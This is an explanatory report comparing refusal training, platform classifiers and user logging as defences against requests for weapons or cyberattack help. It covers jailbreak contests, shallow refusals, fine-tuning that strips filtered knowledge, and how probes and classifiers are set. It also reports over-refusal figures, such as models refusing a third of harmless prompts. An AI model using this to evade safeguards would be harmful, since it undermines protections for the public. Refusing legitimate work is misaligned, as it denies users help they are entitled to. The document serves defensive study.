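# Should dangerous-capability requests be blocked at the model, the platform or through user tracing?

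## Where a dangerous request can be stopped

A dangerous-capability request is a request to an AI system whose answer could materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly with biological or chemical weapons or through attacks on critical computer systems. The companies that build and host AI models have three main ways to deal with these requests. They can train the model to decline (refusal training), run automated checks around the model that block the request or the answer (platform filters), or keep records of what users ask and then identify, ban or report the people behind the worst requests (user tracing). Each method lets some dangerous requests through and hinders some legitimate work, and there is no agreement on how far to rely on each.

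Dangerous-capability requests are a narrow category. Most of what AI companies forbid, such as hateful text or small-time fraud, tends to hurt a few people at a time, so one failure is rarely a catastrophe. Withholding an answer does little to stop a man who plans to stab a colleague, because he needs no technical help, whereas someone who wants to make a pathogen but lacks the skill depends on the answer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model it released in September 2026, treats the two kinds of risk separately. In conversations about violence, OpenAI tests whether the model recognizes intent that no single message reveals, and whether it then de-escalates. OpenAI handles biology, chemistry and cybersecurity under a separate policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework.

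Dangerous-capability requests are hard to sort because much of the knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. A vaccine laboratory may want help finding out why its experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. OpenAI lists that sort of troubleshooting among the tasks it restricts for ordinary users, since the same help would serve someone growing a virus to cause harm. In security, a hospital engineer may want to know whether attackers could use a newly reported flaw against the hospital's servers, and the most convincing evidence is a small working exploit. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such proof-of-concept tasks under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. The tasks were the same in both conditions, so the text of a request cannot determine whether it is acceptable.

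### From the account to the reviewer

When a graduate student types a question about a virus into a small company's study app, up to three firms handle it: the app company, the developer whose model it rents, and perhaps a cloud host that supplies the model, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft. If the student used ChatGPT instead, OpenAI would be both the app company and the developer.

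The app company knows the most about who the student is, including an email address and perhaps a payment card, while the developer may know nothing. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for companies that build on its models, describes a partial remedy called the safety identifier, a stable code that the app company attaches to each end user's requests. The developer can then link one person's requests together and block that person without learning a name. OpenAI recommends the identifier but doesn't require it, and advises making it by hashing (scrambling) the user's email address or internal ID to keep personal information out of the request. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes the same arrangement for requests that pass through an intermediary to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The app company has a reason to cooperate, because OpenAI may suspend its whole organisation if suspicious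 cybersecurity traffic passes a set level and the requests carry no identifiers. A real identity is available only if some party has verified it through a know-your-customer (KYC) check, as a bank does.

The input check comes next. For Astra, OpenAI runs a fast classifier (a smaller automated system that scores text) over the messages in every conversation. It only picks out conversations that touch on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. A slower language model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then places the content of those conversations in a list of threat types. Neither step requires knowing who the user is. The developer controls the check even when another company hosts the model. Under *Covered Models*, a policy for its most capable models, Anthropic applies its real-time classifiers to all traffic, including traffic on other companies' clouds. The cloud host may add its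 own classifiers.

If the question gets through, it reaches the model. The developer has already set the model's tendency to refuse during training. The model works from the conversation, but information about the account can also affect its response. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary, which it switches on for accounts it rates as higher risk.

While the model is composing its answer, a probe can read its internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. In higher-risk uses of Astra, a suspicious pattern pauses the text before it reaches the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. Generation stops if it is, and the text resumes otherwise. An app company cannot build this layer on a model it rents, because it receives only text. The safety reasoner also judges the answers in flagged conversations and blocks those that fall in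 its high-risk classes. The app company can then apply any filter it likes to the finished text, with the advantage of knowing what its app is for.

Nearly all the checks described so far look at one conversation at most, but logs let a provider look across many. In its account of the cyber threat, OpenAI explains that a user can combine steps that are each permissible, spread over several sessions, accounts and products, into a harmful whole. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the same argument for storing traffic long enough to compare it across time and accounts. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days. Some business customers instead have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the provider keeps no copy. As of August 2026, the safety systems that worked with this arrangement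 judged each interaction separately, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

Contracts determine who holds the log, and on Amazon's cloud the terms changed twice in 2026. In April, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, stored no prompts or answers and allowed no human review. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use it on Bedrock only if they let Anthropic hold their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. By November AWS kept the data itself and shared none of it with the models' developers. It retained all traffic for Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers, but only classifier-flagged traffic for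 most OpenAI models. The safeguards that Anthropic announced for large businesses that autumn put the log in cloud storage that the customer controls.

Human review is the last point at which a dangerous request can be stopped. On Microsoft's cloud, authorised Microsoft employees may read flagged prompts and answers, unless the customer has approval for modified monitoring. AWS may have its own staff review flagged Claude traffic. Under Anthropic's new arrangement, the automated flags go to the customer's security team, and nobody at Anthropic needs to look at them. The response depends on severity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists blocking an answer, ending the session and, in severe cases, going to law enforcement.

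A reviewer who can see an account's whole history may still not know who is using the account. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen came through credentials stolen from business customers, so even a verified account can be used by someone else. The developer has the probes and the threat list but may know the student only by an identifier. The app company knows the student's name but doesn't have the developer's tools.

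### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a safeguard. It is universal if it works across most harmful requests in a domain without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI thinks any model built on deep learning probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to ensure that finding one takes a lot of time and resources.

Two rates describe how well a safeguard sorts requests. Recall is the share of harmful requests it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives figures for both. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra's predecessor on biology prompts sorted into benign, dual-use and high-risk. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best systems on this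 test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. Now suppose that a system with the same error rates as Astra's predecessor receives 100,000 biology questions, and that 100 of them are dangerous, a number invented for this example.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 66 | 34 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The system stops 66% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones. Of the 1,065 requests it stops, 999, or about 94%, come from people who meant no harm. Dangerous requests are so rare in this example that wrongly stopping even 1% of the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than correct stops.

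A classifier usually gives each request a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful and harmless requests. If a lower threshold raised recall to 90% and the false-positive rate to 3% (invented figures again), the system would stop 24 more harmful requests and 1,998 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged request. Sending it to a second, more careful check delays it briefly, whereas a researcher whose account is banned could lose weeks of work.

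The table counts requests rather than attackers. OpenAI expects a novice trying to make a biological weapon to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about any single answer slipping past one layer. On that view, 34 missed requests from 34 people are much less alarming than 34 from one person with a universal jailbreak. Only a system that can link requests to one another can distinguish these two cases.

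### The wider range of measures

Refusals, filters and tracing are part of a longer list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts measures against biological misuse by their function:

- Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by removing it from the training data.
- Behavioural alignment shapes how the model responds, and includes refusal training.
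- Detection and intervention covers both real-time filters and the monitoring of a user's behaviour over time.
- Access control governs who may use which capabilities, and includes KYC checks.
- Supporting ecosystem measures help others to block the attack later on, such as the companies that make DNA to order and can screen what customers buy.

The Forum also sorts measures by whether they apply to the model, the system around it, or society at large. User tracing falls under two of its functional categories, since reading logs counts as detection and verifying identity counts as access control. In July 2025, the safety frameworks of all the Forum's member firms included refusal training and automated checks on inputs and outputs, but only some included monitoring of users over time. The Forum still classed identity verification as experimental or proposed.

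*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) instead groups the measures by stage, from training to deployment to later monitoring, with society's resilience as a last layer. It lists five places where a developer or host can watch for problems: the computing hardware, the prompt, the model's internal computations, its written reasoning and its output. By its account, every layer misses some requests, but using several lowers the chance that a request gets past all of them. The Forum adds that the layers should fail independently of one another. Both arrangements assume that someone other than the user runs the model. Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can run it without the filters and the log, leaving only the safeguards the developer built in during training.

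### Which layer should carry the weight

One position is that the model itself should refuse most dangerous requests, because trained refusal is present wherever the model is deployed and doesn't require a record of who is asking. Filters and logs then serve as a backstop for dangerous requests the model fails to refuse.

Advocates of platform filters reply that a developer can adjust or replace a filter without retraining the model, and that a separate filter may still block a jailbreak that works on the model. They would let the model stay broadly helpful and leave the blocking to a component built only for that.

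The case for user tracing is that an attacker can keep rephrasing a blocked question and needs many answers to make progress. A platform can use logs to link these attempts, then ban the user or report them to the police, instead of only refusing each request.

Hardly any large service relies on only one of these layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes combining trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection and disruption, and Anthropic also runs real-time classifiers alongside its logs. The dispute is over which layer should be relied on most and which has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. The Forum notes that monitoring could replace refusals as well as supplement them, because an outright refusal may push a malicious user to vary the attack and become harder to detect. The two companies have differed most openly over logging. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention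 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared their policies in August 2026. Anthropic required 30 days of retention from business customers who wanted Fable 5, while OpenAI was testing a system meant to find patterns of misuse across related interactions and send the company only a narrow safety signal, without storing a copy of the customer's data.

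## The case for training the model to refuse

Refusal training doesn't need logs, user identities or a second system, because it is part of the same parameters that generate the answers. It still works when, for example, a hospital rents the model through another company's cloud with zero data retention. In that case, no reviewer can look back over a week of suspicious requests, and the developer doesn't know who is using the model.

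A model trained to refuse can also refuse in part. It can explain why vaccine makers weaken a virus but leave out the laboratory protocol, whereas a filter that reads finished text mostly has to pass or block the whole answer. This may be the best argument for training the model to refuse, because on dual-use subjects a general answer is often harmless and a detailed one dangerous. The strength of this argument depends on how well training can set the boundary between safe and dangerous detail, and how easily a user can shift it.

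### From a written policy to a trained response

To train a model to refuse, developers first write a policy stating what it may and may not provide in each area, then use that policy to produce training examples. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's method. Engineers attach the relevant policy to a request and instruct a reasoning model to consult it before answering. They save both the reasoning and the answer, and a judge model removes the unsafe examples. The new model then trains on the original request without the policy, so it has to reproduce the reasoning without seeing the rules.

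The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many requests, a grader scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People often do the grading, and Bengio and colleagues point out that human ratings can be inconsistent or systematically wrong. Developers also invent attacks on their own model and train it to resist them, which helps, but people can still invent new attacks that work.

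OpenAI used to reward a model for correctly choosing between complying and refusing, which made its response depend heavily on how a request sounded. Yuan and colleagues show this with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained this way. They asked it twice for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. It gave full specifications when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the opening was slightly blunter.

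### Safe-completions

The replacement, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is based on the safety of the answer and relies much less on guessing the user's motive. The model learns three kinds of response from example conversations. It answers harmless requests in full. When a subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without operational detail. When it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

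During reinforcement learning, the grader gives each answer a safety score, *s*, and a helpfulness score, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Three possible answers to a question about growing a dangerous virus show the effect of multiplying helpfulness by safety, using scores invented for this example. A complete protocol is as helpful as possible but entirely unsafe, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. A bare "I can't help with that" is safe but nearly useless, and might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general explanation of how laboratories contain such viruses, and a referral to the user's biosafety office, might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training favours it. If OpenAI had added the scores instead, the complete protocol would have scored 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

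OpenAI also rewrote the policy behind the safety score. The criterion used to be whether the user seemed to be seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make it materially easier to cause harm, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. Intent now matters only when a user announces a plan to hurt people, in which case the model should refuse even general information that it would give anyone else.

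To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, with one learning to refuse and the other learning safe-completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two released models that differ in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

In the matched pair, the safe-completion model gave safer answers to dual-use prompts than the refusal-trained model, and about equally safe answers to harmless and malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives where the refusal-trained model only declined. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 on safety by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though some of that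 gain may come from its being newer and more capable. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. For the matched pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

On malicious prompts about illicit activity, however, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on safety than the matched refusal-trained model. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor, but this category, which includes weapons and cybercrime, matters most for dangerous-capability requests.

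The biology case study used 620 prompts for which a fully detailed answer could materially help someone cause harm, mixed with harmless prompts that looked similar. The matched pair scored equally on safety, and safe-completions added about half a point of helpfulness. The released models differed more. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, the grader judged 14.7% moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so they measure how severe failures tend to be, not how often they happen.

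Making failures milder helps if OpenAI is right that novices need repeated, specific troubleshooting to make a weapon, because a vague answer gives them little to work with. But the 9,000 prompts came from ordinary traffic, so they are weak evidence about someone who spends weeks trying to get past the model's refusals. Even after later training, Astra's predecessor failed to refuse about a third of SecureBio's high-risk biology prompts.

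### Judging a cyber request by what it would do

Security work has the same problem with stated intent. Linder, Segal and colleagues proposed ignoring it altogether in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (February 2026). Their main example is a request to search a company's cloud storage for files that look like passwords, download them and then clear the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request when it began with a malicious preamble, which an attacker can easily delete, and complied when the wording around the same actions changed.

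The proposal, which came mostly from the security company Irregular, rates the technical substance of a request on five criteria:

- Offensive action contribution: how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
- Offensive risk: how much harm the attack could do, and how likely that harm is.
- Technical complexity: how much expertise the answer would supply.
- Defensive benefit: how much the answer could improve someone's security.
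- Expected frequency for legitimate users: how often defenders ask for this sort of thing.

Experts rated the cloud-storage request as a meaningful contribution to an attack, with medium risk and low to moderate complexity. They saw limited defensive benefit in it and thought legitimate users would rarely make it. The ratings also show where a model might stop partway through a task. Scanning a company's own code for common flaws contributes little to an attack. Writing working exploits for those flaws contributes much more, and finding outside targets and running the exploits against them makes up most of an attack.

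Linder and colleagues leave each developer to decide which combinations to allow, and the choice matters a lot. The strictest of their three sample policies permits only low-risk requests with at least moderate defensive benefit. Under that policy, a model would refuse to help a company review and strengthen its domain-name settings, which the two looser policies would allow. Linder and colleagues did not train a model on any of these policies. Their experts sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task requires, and the frequency ratings depended heavily on where each expert had worked.

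Even perfect ratings would leave some cases unresolved. The hospital engineer who wants a small exploit to test a server asks for the same thing as an attacker, so a rule based on content must either help both or refuse both. Linder and colleagues suggest treating verified users more permissively, but that requires the identity check that refusal training was supposed to avoid.

The rating also covers one request at a time, and the model can't see a user's other sessions, so an attack split into small steps can get past both the rating and the model. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, as an example. A defender of refusal training can answer that a model can weigh everything in the current conversation, and that withholding operational detail from everyone leaves fewer useful pieces to collect. This argument is stronger for biology,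 where the missing detail is often the hard part, than for security, where administrators need many of the pieces every day. Linder and colleagues consider decisions on single prompts necessary but insufficient.

### Shallow and deep refusals

Some researchers suspect that refusal is a thin layer over a model that would otherwise comply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training at the time often mainly affected the first few tokens of an answer. If an answer began without a refusal, the training did little to stop the model from continuing.

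*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, May 2026) looked for a related weakness in how small open-weight models refuse biology requests. It calls a refusal deep if the internal activity associated with hazardous content dies down while the model declines, and shallow if that activity continues. Google's Gemma 2 refused 67 of 100 explicit prompts about hazardous biology, and 39 of those refusals were shallow. The newer Gemma 4 refused 65 of 75 prompts in its normal chat format, but none of the same prompts without that formatting.

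The formatting result is striking but weakly supported. Only 22 of the 75 prompts were close to hazardous, so a model that refused 65 of them must have refused at least 43 that were harmless or dual-use, which means it hardly distinguished dangerous requests from ordinary biology to begin with. In another run, with answers capped at 150 tokens, Gemma 4 refused only 16 of the 75. DeLeeuw built the project over one weekend and warns that many of the internal features may track general technical vocabulary. The study gives reason to test refusals under changed conditions, but it provides little evidence about the largest models.

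Other work suggests that shallowness comes from particular training recipes and that developers can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (May 2026) describes training in stages and measures how strongly the model suppresses an unsafe answer at each token. Total suppression was about three times that of standard training in all three models tested. Suppression also lasted well past the opening, and its average between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale. The models were also more resistant to attacks that skip the opening tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of a model detecting harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. These signs are clearest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and they barely appear in the tokens of the answer itself. So models seem to detect harm late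 in an answer even when they don't refuse.

Making refusals sturdier can make the model worse at everything else. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters in three ways and tried each on 2,000 jailbreak prompts and on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Training method | Jailbreak prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
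|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Copying example answers | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Copying answers with the reasoning behind them | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 3.4% | 31.6% |

Learning from pairs blocked almost all the jailbreaks, but the model then refused nearly a third of the harmless prompts. Training on examples with reasoning kept refusals of harmless prompts below 1% but let through more than a third of the jailbreaks. This tradeoff didn't appear in Llama-3.1-8B, where learning from pairs gave the best result of the three methods on both tests. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method achieved all three of their goals: refusals that don't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that a developer can correct with small edits. They used at most 20,000 training prompts per model, a much smaller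 effort than a large developer's. The table suggests that reporting jailbreak resistance alone can mislead.

### Removing the knowledge itself

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, which soon removes its trained refusals. Even methods designed to make a model unlearn a subject often fail. According to Bengio and colleagues, further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them. Some researchers therefore want to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because a jailbreak can't draw out knowledge that a model never acquired.

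In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether filtering biothreat material out of the training data keeps a model from learning it. Their simplest filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list of biothreat vocabulary, which removed about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version, used only in the last phase of training, passed such documents to a classifier and kept the ones it judged harmless. The filtered models scored near chance on a fill-in test of biothreat knowledge, and their general abilities did not measurably suffer.

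The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on biothreat-related text for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the models still lagged behind the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to undo this safeguard would cost less than $100. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text, and obtaining it may be the real obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

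Filtering also doesn't stop an attacker who can find the right papers and supply what the training left out. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. A later training step that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous material blocked this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. O'Brien has since written on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and that companies may be treating it as a robust solution.

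Outsiders can't freely retrain a model that stays on the developer's servers, and filtering its training data reduces what a successful jailbreak can extract. The published effect is modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed weapons-related text from a model's training data, which cut its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's margin above chance. Its other abilities did not drop significantly at that filter setting. Companies disclose little about what they filter from the training data of released models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model.

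Filtering training data also makes models less useful to legitimate users, mostly in the subjects nearest the danger. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised models that predict the properties of proteins, and compared models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained as much from the increase in size as unfiltered ones did, but at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, they gained only 36% as much. A vaccine researcher would notice that loss, though most other biologists wouldn't. Anyone, including the researcher, could restore the lost performance with public data and less than $80 of computing.

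Part of the damage from filtering comes from discarding whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, observe that unwanted material often sits inside otherwise harmless documents, so useful text is lost too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a different approach, which confines knowledge of the dangerous subject to one set of parameters during training and then sets those parameters to zero. In a test on Wikipedia text, this removed biology knowledge with less loss of other knowledge than filtering caused.

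*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea further with GRAM, a method that gives each dual-use subject its own removable module. When the model is trained on virology, only the virology module is updated. The developer can later delete the module for the public and keep it for a vetted laboratory, without training two models. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes its joint research with the company AE Studio, one training run with four modules produced 16 configurations. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the knowledge was about as hard for attackers to restore. The tests measured how well the models predicted text and did not cover practical tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and it acknowledges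 that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

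## The case for filtering requests and answers on the platform

Training determines most of what a model knows, and how it refuses, before the public uses it. A platform filter runs outside the model, so its operator can change it at any time. Anthropic changed its filters for Claude Fable 5 twice in the summer of 2026 without changing the model itself. In June, after researchers reported a way past the cybersecurity filters, the company trained a new classifier in about two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In August the company replaced the biology classifier because the old one blocked too many harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work, in which staff rewrote the classifier's rules, took comments from experts, produced new training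 examples and retrained it.

Anthropic could have retrained Fable 5 to get the same results only by altering parameters the model also uses to write code and answer medical questions. Such changes can go wrong, as when Nguyen and colleagues' most jailbreak-resistant version of Gemma began refusing nearly a third of harmless prompts. A bad filter can also block good answers, but its developer can remove it in an afternoon without affecting the model's abilities. The developer can also test the filter separately by running it on real traffic without acting on the results, and can adjust its threshold to keep the share of harmless requests it blocks within a chosen limit, which refusal training doesn't allow.

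### Written rules and synthetic examples

Anthropic's filters are the best documented of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the classifier should allow and block. In the chemical-weapons version, the allowed list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed list matters as much as the forbidden one, because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples tends to block chemistry in general.

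Anthropic then turns the rules into training data by using a language model without safety training to write requests in every category and answer each one both harmfully and harmlessly. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. The engineers add a large pool of ordinary questions from contractors to reduce false alarms. They don't have to wait for real users to send dangerous requests, and when a new threat appears, they can add a rule and generate examples of the threat.

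The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the request before the model answered. The other ran alongside the answer and estimated after every token how likely the complete text was to be harmful. When that estimate crossed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. Users could still watch text appear as the model wrote it, but the system had to stop harmful answers instantly. During one trial, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, and Anthropic at first mistook the result for a universal jailbreak.

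Sharma and colleagues set the two thresholds together by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was that the filters could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate for harmless requests in multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

The first prototype had much stricter thresholds for blocking. In a contest with prizes of up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No participant found a single method that got answers to all ten in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy.

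Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the contest prompts against different combinations of safeguards:

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

These figures are the most direct evidence for relying on filters more than on refusals, though they somewhat understate the effect of refusal training. The contestants were attacking a model that already had this training, so they had little reason to send prompts it would plainly refuse. Many had also changed the questions so much to get past the filters that even a model with no safeguards gave nothing harmful, which is why the first row is so low.

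An improved version used smaller, cheaper classifiers with a longer list of allowed subjects. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusals of real traffic. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. It also applies only to chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the broader rules from the contest, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic.

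In February 2025 Anthropic put a model guarded by classifiers online and invited the public to break it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least the first of eight questions, spending roughly 3,700 hours between them. Nobody got past all eight for five days, but then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argues that the test was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have investigated the accounts that kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers on what it found, if it kept records of who sent what.

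Sharma and colleagues also estimate how much occasional misses would help an attacker who needs many answers. Their simple model uses the results of their most successful contestant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't try again. Neither assumption holds for someone with a universal jailbreak, so Anthropic's later tests concentrate on finding such jailbreaks.

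### Reading the request and answer together

In the 2025 design, one classifier checked only the request and another checked only the answer, so an attacker could make each look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then evaluates the answer in light of the request, batch by batch, as the model writes.

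Outside testers could earn up to $35,000 for finding a single method that worked on eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, a little less than half the old rate per query. But at the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced only about four, so luck could account for much of the difference.

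Attacks that get past a filter also tend to make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older system. Its score fell from 74% to 49% under one and to 32% under the other. An attacker who has to disguise everything may therefore get only as much help as a much weaker model would give. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that a more careful attacker could find one that lowers the score less.

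The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small one checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. The small classifier can be set to flag too much, because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

The arithmetic shows where the money goes. Let the large classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. The small one costs about a third as much, checks everything, and passes on about 10% of traffic:

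- first stage: 1 × 0.333 = 0.333
- second stage: 0.10 × 1 = 0.100
- total: 0.433

The cascade uses about 43% as much compute as running the large classifier on everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that (0.333 / 0.433). Cunningham and colleagues measured a larger reduction in compute, 5.4-fold relative to the original exchange classifier, but a factor of three of that reduction came from newer models and better engineering.

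Testers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the two-stage cascade, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier, and none of the five produced answers to every question. However, a footnote in the paper reports that expert testers outside the prize programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Prize contests measure what several hundred motivated people can do, which may be a poor guide to what a small, well-equipped team can do.

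### Probes

Since the first stage made up 77% of the cost, even a free second stage would have saved only 23%. The remaining saving had to come from the classifier that checks everything, and Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe. The probe turns the activations that the model has already computed for each token into a single score:

*p*ₜ = σ(*W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*)

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations from every layer of the model at token *t*, *W* is a list of weights learned in training, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The raw score *z*ₜ is the sum of each activation times its weight, plus *b*. The function σ converts that score to a number between 0 and 1, *p*ₜ, which can serve as the probability that the exchange is harmful.

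One token with an odd score could stop a harmless answer, so during training Cunningham and colleagues average the raw score over the latest 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens in an answer score −4 and the sixteenth scores +6 (these numbers are invented). The last token alone gives a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average score across all sixteen is −3.4, which gives about 3%. With averaging, only a run of suspicious tokens will trigger the probe. In live use, the system instead mixes each new score into a running average, so that it stores one number rather than sixteen.

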